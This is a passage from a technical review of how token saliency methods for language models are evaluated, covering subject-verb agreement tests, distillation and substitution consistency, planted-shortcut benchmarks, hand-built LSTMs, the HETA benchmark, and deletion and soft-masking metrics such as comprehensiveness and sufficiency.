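In the distillation test, SmoothGrad's correlations on the QRNN were close to zero, at 0.043 on PTB and 0.010 on CoNLL. The QRNN student had just one layer fewer than its teacher, a much smaller change than in the transformer student.

### Vector norms, depth and a misplaced noun

The results above depend on giving each word a signed score. When Ding and Koehn used the norm of the smoothed gradient instead, the transformer's pass rates fell to 0.592 on PTB, 0.654 on Syneval, 0.529 on CoNLL and 0.437 on Winobias. Smoothing had almost no benefit for norms.

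This failure is partly due to the test. With only two tags, anything that raises the probability of "singular" lowers the probability of "plural" by the same amount. The gradients of the two probabilities are opposite and have equal norms, so the norm ranks the nouns identically for both tags. But the test requires the ranking to change with the prediction, so a norm might correctly show that both nouns mattered and still fail. Ding and Koehn acknowledge that norms are a poor mathematical fit for their test.

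Ding and Koehn also trained a series of smaller transformers with two, four or eight layers and various widths and numbers of attention heads. Integrated gradients generally did better in the deeper models. SmoothGrad did better in the shallower ones on PTB, but its results on CoNLL hardly varied. The trends were noisy, and changing the width or the number of heads had no clear effect. Extrapolating from these trends to a current model would be unsafe, and Ding and Koehn recommend testing saliency methods on the exact model one wants to explain.

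Distillation could change the quality of the scores. For the QRNN, integrated gradients passed 80% of the Syneval cases with the original model and 98% with the student, and the correlation in the substitution test rose from 0.448 to 0.733. For the transformer, using the student barely changed SmoothGrad's pass rates but raised its correlation on Winobias from 0.775 to 0.932.

One sentence in the paper begins "The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery", and the distilled transformer correctly predicted a singular verb. The subject is "fact", but the vanilla gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all gave "recovery" the highest score. All three pass the cue and attractor test because any singular noun counts as a cue. They would fail Poerner and colleagues' stricter test, which requires the subject to have the highest score.

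Either the three methods share the same error, or the model used the nearest singular noun and got the right answer by luck. Ding and Koehn lean towards the second explanation. They note that researchers who train extra layers to look for grammatical knowledge usually assume that a correct prediction came from the correct word, and they call for more work on other cues. Their tests can't distinguish the two explanations, since related methods may well make the same mistake.

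### Does the new layer explain the original model?

The scores explain the predictions of the model with its new output layer, not those of the original model. Everything beneath the new layer stays the same, but the layer learns its own way of extracting grammatical number from the model's vectors. It might use different information from what the original model uses to choose between "is" and "are". The transformer's 59% accuracy on Syneval was also measured with the new layer, and the original model might have chosen the right verb more or less often.

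Ding and Koehn reply that the new layer filters out gradients unrelated to agreement, so the explanation is of the same thing that the grammatical labels describe. Hao (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, provides some supporting evidence from another model. BERT's choice of verb form depends on a linear encoding of the subject's number, which is the kind of information a single new layer can extract. This makes it more likely that the new layer and the original model use the same information, but doesn't show that they do in these three models. Explaining the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" would also isolate agreement, without replacing any part of the model.

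### Do the student and the teacher compute alike?

The distillation test assumes that a student trained to imitate a teacher's outputs also works similarly to the teacher. The transformer's student did not match its teacher's outputs very closely, since it had a perplexity of 25 and the teacher had 18. The model assumption applies only to models that make the same predictions, but Ding and Koehn do not mention excluding cases in which the student and teacher predicted different tags. Their published code saves the scores for both tags in every example.

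Later research gives further reasons for doubt. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026), which examines GPT-2 and its distilled version, cites earlier findings that distillation reorganises a model's components and favours simpler solutions. *Distilled Circuits* (2025) studies this kind of reorganisation. In image recognition, *Transferring Visual Explanations* (2026) compared ways of distilling a 152-layer teacher network into a 34-layer student. Giving the teacher's outputs more weight in training made the student less accurate, and its saliency maps located objects less well.

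A low correlation between student and teacher could therefore mean either that the scores are unfaithful or that they faithfully describe two models that work differently. The QRNN results could reflect such a difference, because the jump in pass rates after distillation suggests that something about the network changed.

### Can substitution change the model's reasoning?

The same problem affects the substitution test. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) list Ding and Koehn's paper among several that judge saliency methods by whether scores stay the same for similar inputs. They object that the scores may change because the model's reasoning has changed. In the example about the gift, a person would treat "nun" and "woman" alike, but a language model might not.

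Ju and colleagues tested this with a classifier that could use only part of its input. One component selected 20% of the words in a film review, and another decided from those words alone whether the review was positive. The selected words therefore show what information the decision used. They then replaced up to 10% of each review's words with near-synonyms, searching for versions that left the decision unchanged but altered the selection as much as possible. For 32% of the reviews, they found a version whose selected words had no overlap with the original ones. This rose to 51% when they allowed up to 20% of the words to be replaced.

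This shows that a model can reach the same answer on nearly identical texts through different reasoning. However, it exaggerates how often the problem would arise in Ding and Koehn's test, because they used ordinary template substitutions and did not search for the most disruptive ones. They do suggest that future tests could generate substitutions automatically with techniques for finding adversarial inputs, which is close to what Ju and colleagues did. Such a test would be especially likely to count a change in the model's reasoning as a fault in the saliency method.

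Ju and colleagues recommend excluding predictions in which the model has little confidence, since its reasoning is more likely to be unstable there. This matters for Syneval, where the transformer chose correctly between two tags only 59% of the time.

### Could scores pass without reflecting the model?

Scores can also be consistent without depending on the model. A method that scored words by their position, with 1 for the first word, 2 for the second and so on, would have a perfect correlation in the distillation test, and in the substitution test whenever the two sentences had the same length. Ding and Koehn report chance levels for the plausibility test but no comparable control for the consistency tests, such as the correlation between the scores of two unrelated models.

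This weakens the case for SmoothGrad in particular. Averaging over noisy embeddings makes each score depend less on the exact word and more on the region of embedding space around it. That alone should make the scores somewhat more consistent after a substitution, even if they are no more faithful.

Scores based on position would fail Ding and Koehn's cue and attractor test, but a program with no information about how the model reached its prediction could pass all of their tests. Suppose the program takes the tag to be explained, uses a grammar tagger to find the nouns whose number matches it, and gives each of those nouns a score of 1 and every other word 0. It would pass every cue and attractor case for verb number, including those in which the model predicted the wrong tag. Its scores would be identical for the teacher and the student, and would stay the same after any substitution that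 kept the number and position of the nouns.

Unlike this program, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients use the model's gradients. Still, the example shows that a method can pass both kinds of test without being faithful. Ding and Koehn claim only that passing both is a minimum requirement.

### What if the model used the wrong noun?

The cue and attractor test also assumes that the model relied on a noun that fits its prediction, but some agreement errors suggest otherwise. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) notes that models are less accurate when an attractor stands between subject and verb, and that they may be following specific patterns or surface-level shortcuts instead of a general rule. In *Assessing the influence of attractor-verb distance on grammatical agreement* (2023), a language model accepted an ungrammatical sentence because the verb agreed with a nearby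 attractor, an error people mostly avoided.

Ding and Koehn's rule for unexpected predictions handles the simplest version of this problem, where an attractor misleads the model. It doesn't help when the model is right for the wrong reason, or when no noun caused the prediction. On Winobias, the transformer predicted "masculine" 78% of the time, although every sentence has one male and one female noun. Some of that preference probably comes from a general tendency to predict masculine pronouns. SmoothGrad passed 99% of these cases by scoring the male noun above the female one, but this doesn't show that either noun had much effect.

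The model may also base its prediction on a word that isn't a noun. One Syneval sentence begins "the consultant that loves the parents", where the verb "loves" shows that "consultant" is singular. Hao found that when a sentence contains an extra verb like this, BERT's encodings of the subject's number spread to other positions in its middle layers. A faithful explanation might therefore give "loves" the highest score, but the test would use only the scores of "consultant" and "parents".

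Ding and Koehn acknowledge that the grammatical labels cover only the cues and attractors, but point out that the consistency tests cover every word. Those tests can show that the score for "loves" is stable, but not that it is correct.

Like Jacovi and Goldberg, Ju and colleagues reject human expectations as a standard of correctness. They trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about a text, and it gave the same answer in 64% of cases after they deleted the question. A person would need the question, so an explanation that gave it little weight would look wrong but might be accurate. Subject-verb agreement is a better test case than most because grammar ties the verb to one noun, and a model that predicts verbs well across many hard sentences must be tracking subjects to some extent. Ding and Koehn's results are therefore better evidence about averages than about any single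 sentence.

### Later tests on larger models

Two later studies applied agreement tests to larger transformers. Both kept the original output layer and explained the difference between two logits. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, used models of up to 1.5 billion parameters from the GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM families. They discarded two groups of sentences in which words such as "many" and "most" revealed the number of the subject, the problem that "few" had posed in 2018. Their own method, ALTI-Logit, traces how much each token adds to the logits through the layers. It matched the grammatical evidence better than gradient norms, gradient × input or the effect of deleting each token.

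Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, found an error in Ding and Koehn's natural sentences. The first subject in each sentence was treated as the correct answer, even if the verb belonged to a different subject. Correcting this raised ALTI-Logit's score on the smallest GPT-2 from about 0.60 to 0.81, on a scale where 1 means that the correct subject always ranked first.

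Arras and colleagues then ran their own test on about 29,000 natural sentences, using only correct predictions. This table gives the share of cases in which the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens:

| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
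| Gradient norm | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| AttnLRP | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

Gradient × input was close to random on GPT-2 and only moderately better on Llama. This agrees with Ding and Koehn's result for their unsmoothed scores on PTB and extends it to a model more than ten times as large.

The gradient norm, which had done badly in the earlier tests, clearly beat gradient × input on BERT and GPT-2. Using only correct predictions probably helped, because a method then has to find the influential noun but not show which tag that noun made more likely. Ding and Koehn's results weakly suggest the same pattern. When their transformer predicted the expected tag on PTB, the norm of the vanilla gradient passed 62% of cases and the signed score 55%. But on Llama the norm was barely better than random, and Arras and colleagues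 could not explain why the best method differs between model families.

Arras and colleagues showed that AttnLRP, the best method on Llama, can be computed as gradient × input after changing how gradients pass back through a few types of layer. Ordinary gradient × input may therefore perform poorly on these models because those layers distort the gradients, not because it multiplies gradients by embeddings.

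Neither study included SmoothGrad, and Arras and colleagues also left out integrated gradients. They objected to the extra computation and to settings such as the noise level and the baseline, which users can't tune without knowing the right answer. Ding and Koehn had tuned their settings on a small set of held-out examples. An agreement test could provide such examples for a current model too, but a noise level that works for predicting whether a verb is singular or plural may not suit a prediction about a fact or a film review.

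## Tests with planted shortcuts and known evidence

Agreement tests use grammar to infer which noun a model probably used. A more direct approach is to control what the model learns. If a model gets predictions right that it could get right only by using certain tokens, a faithful saliency method should rank those tokens above all others. Sarpong and Commey value this design because it provides a controlled ground truth for what the model relies on, which human annotations of important words can't provide.

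Classifiers often learn shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but not in general. Bastings and colleagues give the example of BERT film-review classifiers that largely ignored the rest of a review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". A developer would want saliency scores to expose such shortcuts, but in ordinary data nobody knows in advance which ones a model has learned, so Bastings and colleagues planted their own.

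### Planting a shortcut

They used three kinds of shortcut, all built from special tokens:

- **Single token:** a text containing "#0" has label 0, and a text containing "#1" has label 1.
- **Token in context:** "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if another special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** "#0" and "#1" both appear, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The two-token shortcuts resemble the rating example, where "3" reveals little without "out of 10" after it. The protocol works as follows:

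1. Add the special tokens to the vocabulary. They never occur in the original data, so no existing text contradicts the rule.
2. Copy a random text, insert the tokens at random positions, and set the label by the rule. Repeat until the dataset is 20% larger.
3. For two-token shortcuts, also insert one of the tokens into some original texts without changing their labels, so that neither token is predictive by itself.
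4. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data.
5. Test both on new texts that all contain the shortcut. The first model should score close to 100% and the second about 50%, the level of guessing.
6. Rank the tokens in these texts by saliency score and see where the planted ones fall.

The 100% result shows that the model learned the rule, and the 50% result shows that nothing else in the texts predicts the label. The second check matters because a planted clue may not be the only one. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) re-examined an image dataset whose designers had assumed that a model would need the background to tell dogs from birds. A model trained on it could also reach high accuracy using the animals alone.

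Bastings and colleagues' models passed both checks. Accuracy was at least 99.7% with the shortcut data and always 50% without it. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by no more than 0.6 percentage points.

The checks are less conclusive for two-token shortcuts. Every text in the final test contains the complete shortcut, so a model could score 100% by looking only for whichever of "#0" and "#1" comes first. Step 3 penalises this during training, but testing on texts with only one planted token would have shown directly whether the model still did it.

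### Precision@k and mean rank

Let $k$ be the number of planted tokens, and let $\text{top}_r$ be the $r$ highest-scoring tokens in a text. Then for that text

$$\text{precision@}k = \frac{|\text{top}_k \cap \text{planted}|}{k}, \qquad \text{rank} = \min\{r : \text{planted} \subseteq \text{top}_r\}$$

Precision@k is the share of planted tokens that appear in the top $k$, and the rank is how far down the list a reader must go to find them all. Both are averaged over all texts.

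Suppose the text is "a #0 slow film with #1 real charm", and a method ranks its tokens like this:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | #0 | slow | charm | #1 | film | real | with | a |

With two planted tokens, $k$ is 2. Only "#0" is in the top two, so precision@2 is 0.5. "#1" is in fourth place, so the rank is 4, and the best possible rank is 2. If "#1" had come last, precision@2 would still be 0.5, but the rank would be 8.

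### Results for BERT and the LSTM

Bastings and colleagues planted each shortcut in short film reviews (SST2), film reviews about ten times as long (IMDB) and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They tested BERT, with 109 million parameters, and an LSTM with about 5 million. The table gives precision averaged over the three datasets, with the logit as the target:

| Method | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, ordered | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, ordered |
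|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| IG, zero baseline | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| IG, mask (BERT) or unknown-word token (LSTM) | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| IG, padding | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

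Random rankings of the LSTM's texts had a precision of 0.1 or less, so even the weak methods did better than chance. Each result comes from a single training run, which makes small differences unreliable.

The gradient norm was almost perfect on BERT, where its mean rank, rounded to a whole number, was the best possible for every dataset and shortcut. On the LSTM, it usually found one token of a pair and missed the other. For ordered pairs in long reviews, a reader would have had to check 50 tokens on average to find both.

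Gradient × input showed the opposite pattern, always finding single tokens on the LSTM but falling to a precision of 0.35 for a token in context in long reviews. Its mean rank there was 212, worse than the 161 for random rankings, so it must often have ranked one of the two tokens near the bottom. This would happen if that token had a negative score.

Precision also depended on how the gradient was reduced to one score per token. On BERT, the L1 and L2 norms did equally well, but averaging the gradient's entries, which lets positive and negative values cancel, reduced precision to about 0.4. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who used averages in 2021, found single-token shortcuts in SST2 only 12–13% of the time.

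The choice of baseline greatly affected the precision of integrated gradients on BERT. When the shortcut was a single token in long reviews, precision was 0.99 with the mask baseline, 0.59 with zero and 0.28 with padding. The mask also did better than padding in Enguehard's deletion tests.

Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 rarely helped. The exception was the token-in-context shortcut on BERT, with a mask baseline and the probability as the target, where precision on short reviews rose from 0.37 to 0.48.

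Explaining the probability instead of the logit could reduce precision more. For single tokens in Wikipedia comments, it cut the precision of the mask baseline from 0.69 to 0.27. The gradient norm and gradient × input were unaffected, because in a two-class model the switch can change rankings only for methods that combine gradients from several points. The same is true of the choice between probability and log-probability.

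LIME hides random subsets of tokens and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions. On BERT, increasing the number of altered texts from 100 to 1,000 raised its precision for single tokens in Wikipedia comments from 0.67 to 0.98. Increasing it to 3,000, the number used in the table, added little. LIME was the only method with an average of about 0.75 or more in every column, but it runs the model thousands of times per explanation.

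### Why the gradient norm did well on BERT

Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, which gives gradients a direct route back to the input. They did not test this, and it does not explain why gradient × input, which uses the same gradients, did so badly on BERT.

Layer normalisation may partly explain this. Before its first layer, BERT subtracts the mean of each token vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so halving the vector before this step leaves the output essentially unchanged. If Bastings and colleagues took gradients with respect to the vectors before normalisation, each gradient would be almost at right angles to its vector. Gradient × input would then be close to zero for every token, however much the model relied on it, while the gradient norm would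 still reflect the output's sensitivity to changes in other directions.

This conjecture would also explain why, on BERT, integrated gradients with a zero baseline had exactly the same precision as gradient × input in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, whatever the number of steps or the target. If shrinking the vectors hardly changes the prediction until they are almost zero, every step along the path produces the same ranking.

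The shortcut test also suits the norm because a method only has to find the tokens that mattered, not determine whether they favoured the predicted label. Ding and Koehn's agreement test does require a sign. The norm did badly on it, and SmoothGrad, which the shortcut test did not include, did best on the transformer. The two results are compatible, but they undermine any general advice to avoid the norm because it has no sign. Bastings and colleagues recommend the norm for checking whether a simple combination of tokens determines BERT's label. Their LSTM results show that this advice doesn't apply to every network, and Arras and colleagues found the norm barely better than random on Llama.

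### Networks built by hand

Training can make a model depend on certain tokens, but how the model uses them remains unknown. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, therefore set the weights of four small LSTMs by hand. One network decided whether a string had more a's than b's, and another predicted the next closing bracket. The other two both decided whether a string contained any of the pairs ab, bc, cd or dc, with the letters in that order but not necessarily adjacent. One did this by counting letters and pairs, and the other by moving between a fixed set of states as it read.

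Both networks classified every string correctly, but their saliency scores were very different. Hao measured this by deleting the highest-scoring letter, recomputing the scores and repeating until no pair remained. The table gives the average percentage of each string deleted, where lower is better:

| Method | Counting network | State-based network |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 42.7 | 42.7 |
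| Integrated gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| Gradient × input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Deleting one letter at a time | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Random order | 96.1 | 96.1 |

Integrated gradients was close to ideal on one network but close to random on the other. A developer who sees only a trained model's predictions can't tell which kind of mechanism it uses, or therefore which result to expect. On the bracket network, all the gradient methods gave scores of zero because its components were fully saturated.

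Integrated gradients also gave visibly different scores for three versions of the counting network, even though all three classified every string identically and their counters differed by less than 0.001. This doesn't violate implementation invariance, because the versions agreed on real strings but could differ along the path from the zero baseline.

These networks are extreme cases because Hao deliberately pushed their components to the limits of their range. Trained networks are usually less rigid. *AttributionLab* (2023) also uses fully synthetic settings. It acknowledges that they may look primitive compared with real data and trained networks, but recommends them as a controlled check before using a method in practice.

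Hao's standard of correctness is also debatable in places. In "aacb", either a can pair with the b, so Hao expected non-zero scores for both. On the counting network, gradient × input and single deletions gave both a's zero, because removing one leaves the other to complete the pair. Zero is the correct effect of deleting one a, so it is an error only if the scores are meant to show which letters the network counted.

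### Random labels and artificial grammars

Zhou and colleagues made the labels in real data depend on a planted clue by destroying their original connection to the inputs. They kept each label with probability $r$ and flipped it otherwise, then planted the clue by altering the input according to the resulting label. Without the clue, a model's expected accuracy can't exceed the larger of $r$ and $1 - r$. When $r = 0.5$, accuracy well above one half must come from the clue.

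The saliency tests used only images, which were bird photographs altered by watermarks, blurring and other changes. In models with over 95% accuracy, nearly all of the total score should have fallen on the altered region. SHAP did best, placing 69% of the score there on average when the region covered 40% of the image, while the gradient and SmoothGrad did worse. Watermarks were often easier to detect when their presence determined the label than when their absence did. A text classifier can also rely on a word's absence, but token scores can't show this because only tokens in the input receive scores.

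Zhou and colleagues' text experiments covered attention weights and models that select words before classifying. In randomly labelled beer reviews, they changed every article to "the" for one label and "a" for the other. The classifier was over 97% accurate, but the articles received only 8.6% of the attention, close to their 7.9% share of the words. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing a method before using it to explain a real model, by training a similar model to use a known feature and checking whether the method highlights it.

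In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) tested methods that score pairs of tokens. They trained small networks to recognise strings from artificial grammars with 100% accuracy. In one grammar, a string is valid if its first two symbols are identical, so neither symbol is informative without the other. A faithful method should give that pair the highest score. They converted the pair's rank into a number from 0 to 1, where 1 means the pair always ranked highest and about 0.5 is random.

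Integrated Hessians applies integrated gradients twice to measure how one token affects another's contribution. It scored 0.81 with a zero baseline, 1.00 when averaged over baselines drawn from valid strings, and 0.31 when those strings were invalid. On a grammar of nested brackets, the best baseline replaced each bracket with the other type. With that baseline, the effect of removing two brackets together identified the matching pairs perfectly, while a zero baseline scored 0.68.

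English has no equivalent of swapping bracket types. Jumelet and Zuidema also tested a RoBERTa model that judges whether English sentences are acceptable. The zero baseline gave some of the best results there, and Integrated Hessians scored only 0.58 with it. They conclude that success on a small artificial task may not predict success on natural language. The comparison is imperfect because the English test relies on the assumption that each word interacts most strongly with the word it depends on grammatically, which may not be true of the model.

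### Decoder-only models and the HETA benchmark

Most of these experiments involve small networks or older classifiers. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) also studies classification. It compares integrated gradients and LIME with a method that finds the attention heads whose output changes when a shortcut is present, then traces their contribution back to individual tokens.

Pramanik and colleagues, whose flat-path argument against integrated gradients came up earlier, test their own method, HETA, on decoder-only models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. HETA gives each context token $i$ the score

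$$M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

where $M_i$ is the token's share of the attention flowing to the predicted position, weighted by the size of the vectors that attention moves. $S_i$ estimates the second derivatives of the target's log-probability, which show how quickly the gradient changes as the token's embedding changes. $I_i$ is the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the model's next-token predictions with and without the token masked. Pramanik and colleagues set both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to 0.5. None of the terms can be negative, so the score doesn't show whether a token favoured or opposed the prediction.

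The benchmark contains 2,000 texts. Each joins a story passage from NarrativeQA to a science passage from SciQ and ends with a question about the science. In one example, a woman returns to her village after a storm, the next sentence says that photosynthesis occurs mainly in leaves, and the question is where photosynthesis occurs. A good method should score the relevant words in the science passage highly and the story words near zero.

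GPT-4o and GPT-5 marked the words needed for the answer, and the benchmark keeps only those that both chose. In a check of 200 texts by two human experts, 93% of the marked words were correct, and the marks covered 88% of the words that the experts considered necessary. The benchmark's measure, Dependent Sentence Attribution, is the total score on the marked words minus the total score on the story:

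| Method | GPT-J 6B | Llama 3.1 70B | Phi-3 14B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.34 | −0.28 | −0.41 | −0.31 |
| Attention rollout | −0.44 | −0.39 | −0.52 | −0.41 |
| ReAgent | 3.60 | 3.78 | 3.35 | 3.50 |
| HETA | 4.80 | 5.10 | 4.25 | 4.65 |

These figures don't fit the measure's definition. Pramanik and colleagues say they scaled the scores in each text to add up to 1. HETA's scores are never negative, so its result could not exceed 1 with this scaling, but the paper reports results as high as 5.10. Until someone explains this discrepancy, the size of HETA's lead means little.

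The negative results for integrated gradients are also hard to interpret, because the story always comes first. Liu and colleagues found that integrated gradients favoured the earliest tokens in their LLaMA example, and a method with that bias would do badly here wherever the evidence was. Rerunning the test with the passages swapped would separate the effect of this bias from a failure to identify the evidence.

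More fundamentally, the models do not have to use the science passage, because a large language model already knows where photosynthesis occurs and might answer correctly without reading it. The marked words are the ones a reader would need, so agreement with them is evidence of plausibility. Removing the science passage and checking whether accuracy drops sharply would serve the same purpose as Bastings and colleagues' 50% check.

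Pramanik and colleagues also report tests that alter the input according to the saliency scores and measure the effect on the output. With GPT-J on a task where related words are far apart, HETA scored 10.3 on one such measure and integrated gradients scored 1.87. On a more traditional deletion measure, the results were closer, at 0.60 and 0.52. HETA has an advantage in tests like these because its saliency scores are based partly on the effect of masking each token.

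The benchmark and the perturbation tests can also rank other methods in opposite orders. ReAgent, a method designed for generated text, scored far higher than integrated gradients on the science passages. But on the measure where HETA scored 10.3, integrated gradients beat ReAgent on all three tasks tested with GPT-J.

### Simple rules and shared credit

Planted shortcuts are much easier to find than many of the patterns that models learn from real data. A special token that always determines the label should stand out, but a real prediction may combine weak evidence from dozens of ordinary words. In that case there is no short list of correct tokens to check against. The planted tokens are also new to the model, while an actor's name or a rating has an embedding shaped by earlier training. Bastings and colleagues chose rules about specific words partly because highlights can display them.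 They doubt that a person could recognise even a simple rule about grammar and position from a dozen highlighted words.

Choosing between two labels is also a much narrower task than choosing the next token from a large vocabulary. Researchers could teach a decoder-only model a planted rule in the same way, but success there would still show only that a method can find that kind of rule.

Precision@k doesn't show how much credit each token in a planted pair should get. If a model recognises the pair "#0" and "#1" and every other token scores 0.01, giving the pair 0.5 and 0.5 would yield perfect precision, and so would 0.9 and 0.02. An equal split seems reasonable if the prediction needs both tokens. But in the ordered-pair shortcut, the first token indicates the label and the second mainly confirms that the rule applies, which could justify giving the first more credit. The rule is enough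 to identify the tokens that matter, but dividing credit between them requires a definition of influence.

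## Tests that delete or mask highly ranked tokens

Researchers know which tokens should rank highest when they have planted a shortcut, but not for an ordinary film review or prompt. Many therefore delete the tokens that a method ranks highest and check whether the prediction changes. This test needs no human labels and works on any model they can run, but it relies on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption, that tokens contribute independently.

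### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and deletion curves

DeYoung and colleagues defined the two standard measures in 2020. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the model's original prediction when it reads the text $x$, and let $R$ be the $k$ highest-scoring tokens. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \text{ without } R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(R \text{ alone})$$

Good saliency scores should give high comprehensiveness, because removing the important tokens should hurt the prediction, and low sufficiency, because those tokens alone should nearly preserve it.

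Suppose a classifier reads the four-token review "a truly dull film" and gives these invented probabilities:

| Text | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| a truly dull film | 0.90 |
| a truly dull | 0.88 |
| truly dull | 0.87 |
| dull | 0.80 |
| a truly film | 0.55 |
| a film | 0.52 |
| film | 0.52 |
| a | 0.51 |
| (nothing) | 0.50 |

With $k = 1$, a method that ranks "dull" first has a comprehensiveness of 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35 and a sufficiency of 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. A method that ranks "film" first has a comprehensiveness of 0.02 and a sufficiency of 0.38, so it does worse on both.

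A deletion curve avoids the choice of $k$ by plotting the probability as tokens are removed one at a time, from the highest score to the lowest. With the order "dull", "truly", "film", "a", the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.55, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50. With the order "film", "a", "truly", "dull", it stays at 0.80 or above until the last step. The areas under the two curves are 0.57 and 0.81, and a smaller area means a better ranking. An insertion curve starts from an empty text and adds the tokens in the same order, so a larger area is better.

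Papers often change these definitions. Some plot the share of predictions that flip instead of the remaining probability. Others reverse the sufficiency scale so that higher is better, so a high score under the same column name can be good in one paper and bad in another.

### Texts with holes

The main objection is that deleting "dull" leaves broken text like "a truly film", but the classifier was trained on complete sentences. If its probability drops to 0.55, that might be because "dull" was important or because the text no longer makes sense. Replacing "dull" with a zero vector or a padding token has the same problem. Researchers have tried several ways to fix this.

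One way to make masked texts familiar to the model is to retrain it on them, which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019 as ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The researcher masks the top-ranked tokens in every training and test text, trains a new model on the result, and compares its accuracy with that of a model retrained after random masking. But comparing five methods at five levels of masking, with five training runs each, requires training 125 models, which is infeasible for a large language model.

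ROAR also measures how much accuracy a retrained model loses without the masked tokens, which is slightly different from how much the original model relied on them. If a review contains both "dull" and "boring", and the original model used only "dull", the retrained model can switch to "boring" and lose no accuracy. A recursive version for text recalculates the scores after each round of retraining, so it can find and mask "boring" in the next round. But from the second round on, the scores explain a retrained model instead of the original. The retrained model can also learn the label from the position of the masks, for example if a method masks mostly the ends of positive reviews and the beginnings of negative ones.

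A fix that takes less compute is to include masked texts when fine-tuning the model, before computing saliency scores. Madsen and colleagues cite earlier work that did this. One training run then serves every saliency method and every level of masking. However, the explanation applies to the fine-tuned model, and fine-tuning changes a model's existing representations.

It is also possible to leave the model alone and fill the hole with real words. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, average over every token that could stand in the position. If $p$ is the prompt, $r$ the response and $i$ the position, the score is

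$$A_i = \log \frac{\Pr(r \mid p)}{\sum_v \Pr(r \mid p \text{ with } v \text{ at } i)\,\Pr(v \mid \text{rest of } p)}$$

where $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary. Both probabilities in the sum come from the model itself. Tokens that fit the context get most of the weight, so unnatural texts hardly count.

Suppose only "dull" and "great" could fill the gap, and they are equally likely. The response "negative" has a probability of 0.9 after "dull" and 0.1 after "great", so the average is 0.5 and the score of "dull" is log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If the rest of the review makes "dull" 98% likely, the average rises to 0.884 and the score falls to about 0.02. The score is this low because the model could have predicted the word from the rest of the review, even if it relied on the word when it was there.

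In experiments by Shilpika and colleagues, tokens with scores near zero were mostly ones that the rest of the prompt already implied. A negative score means that other tokens would have made the response more likely. In one prompt for Llama-3.2-1B, which began with "Passage" and ended with a question, the second half of the word "Passage" had a negative score, and the model preferred a token that would complete "Sentence". Replacing "Passage" with "Sentence" changed a garbled answer into a coherent one.

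The exact calculation takes a lot of compute. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 30-token prompt requires evaluating three million altered prompts. Shilpika and colleagues used seven short prompts and models with at most 1.7 billion parameters.

### Soft masking and the number of words kept

Zhao and Aletras proposed soft masking in 2023, partly to avoid the damage that deleting whole groups of tokens does to a text. It treats each saliency score as a probability. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Grad-ELLM*, describe the procedure as follows:

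1. Start with scores between 0 and 1.
2. To test sufficiency, keep each token's embedding with a probability equal to its score, and otherwise replace the embedding with zeros. To test comprehensiveness, do the reverse, so that high-scoring tokens are the most likely to disappear.
3. Run the model and compute the Hellinger distance between its new next-token probabilities and the original ones. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.
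4. Compare this distance with $\Delta_0$, the distance that results from zeroing every embedding.

If $\Delta_{\text{keep}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{remove}}$ are the distances in the two tests, then

$$\text{soft sufficiency} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{soft comprehensiveness} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0}$$

and higher is better for both.

Soft masking tests the sizes of the scores as well as their order, but the objection about unnatural texts still applies to this form of it. The test chooses randomly which tokens to mask, but it either keeps each token's embedding whole or replaces it with a zero vector, as an ordinary masking test does.

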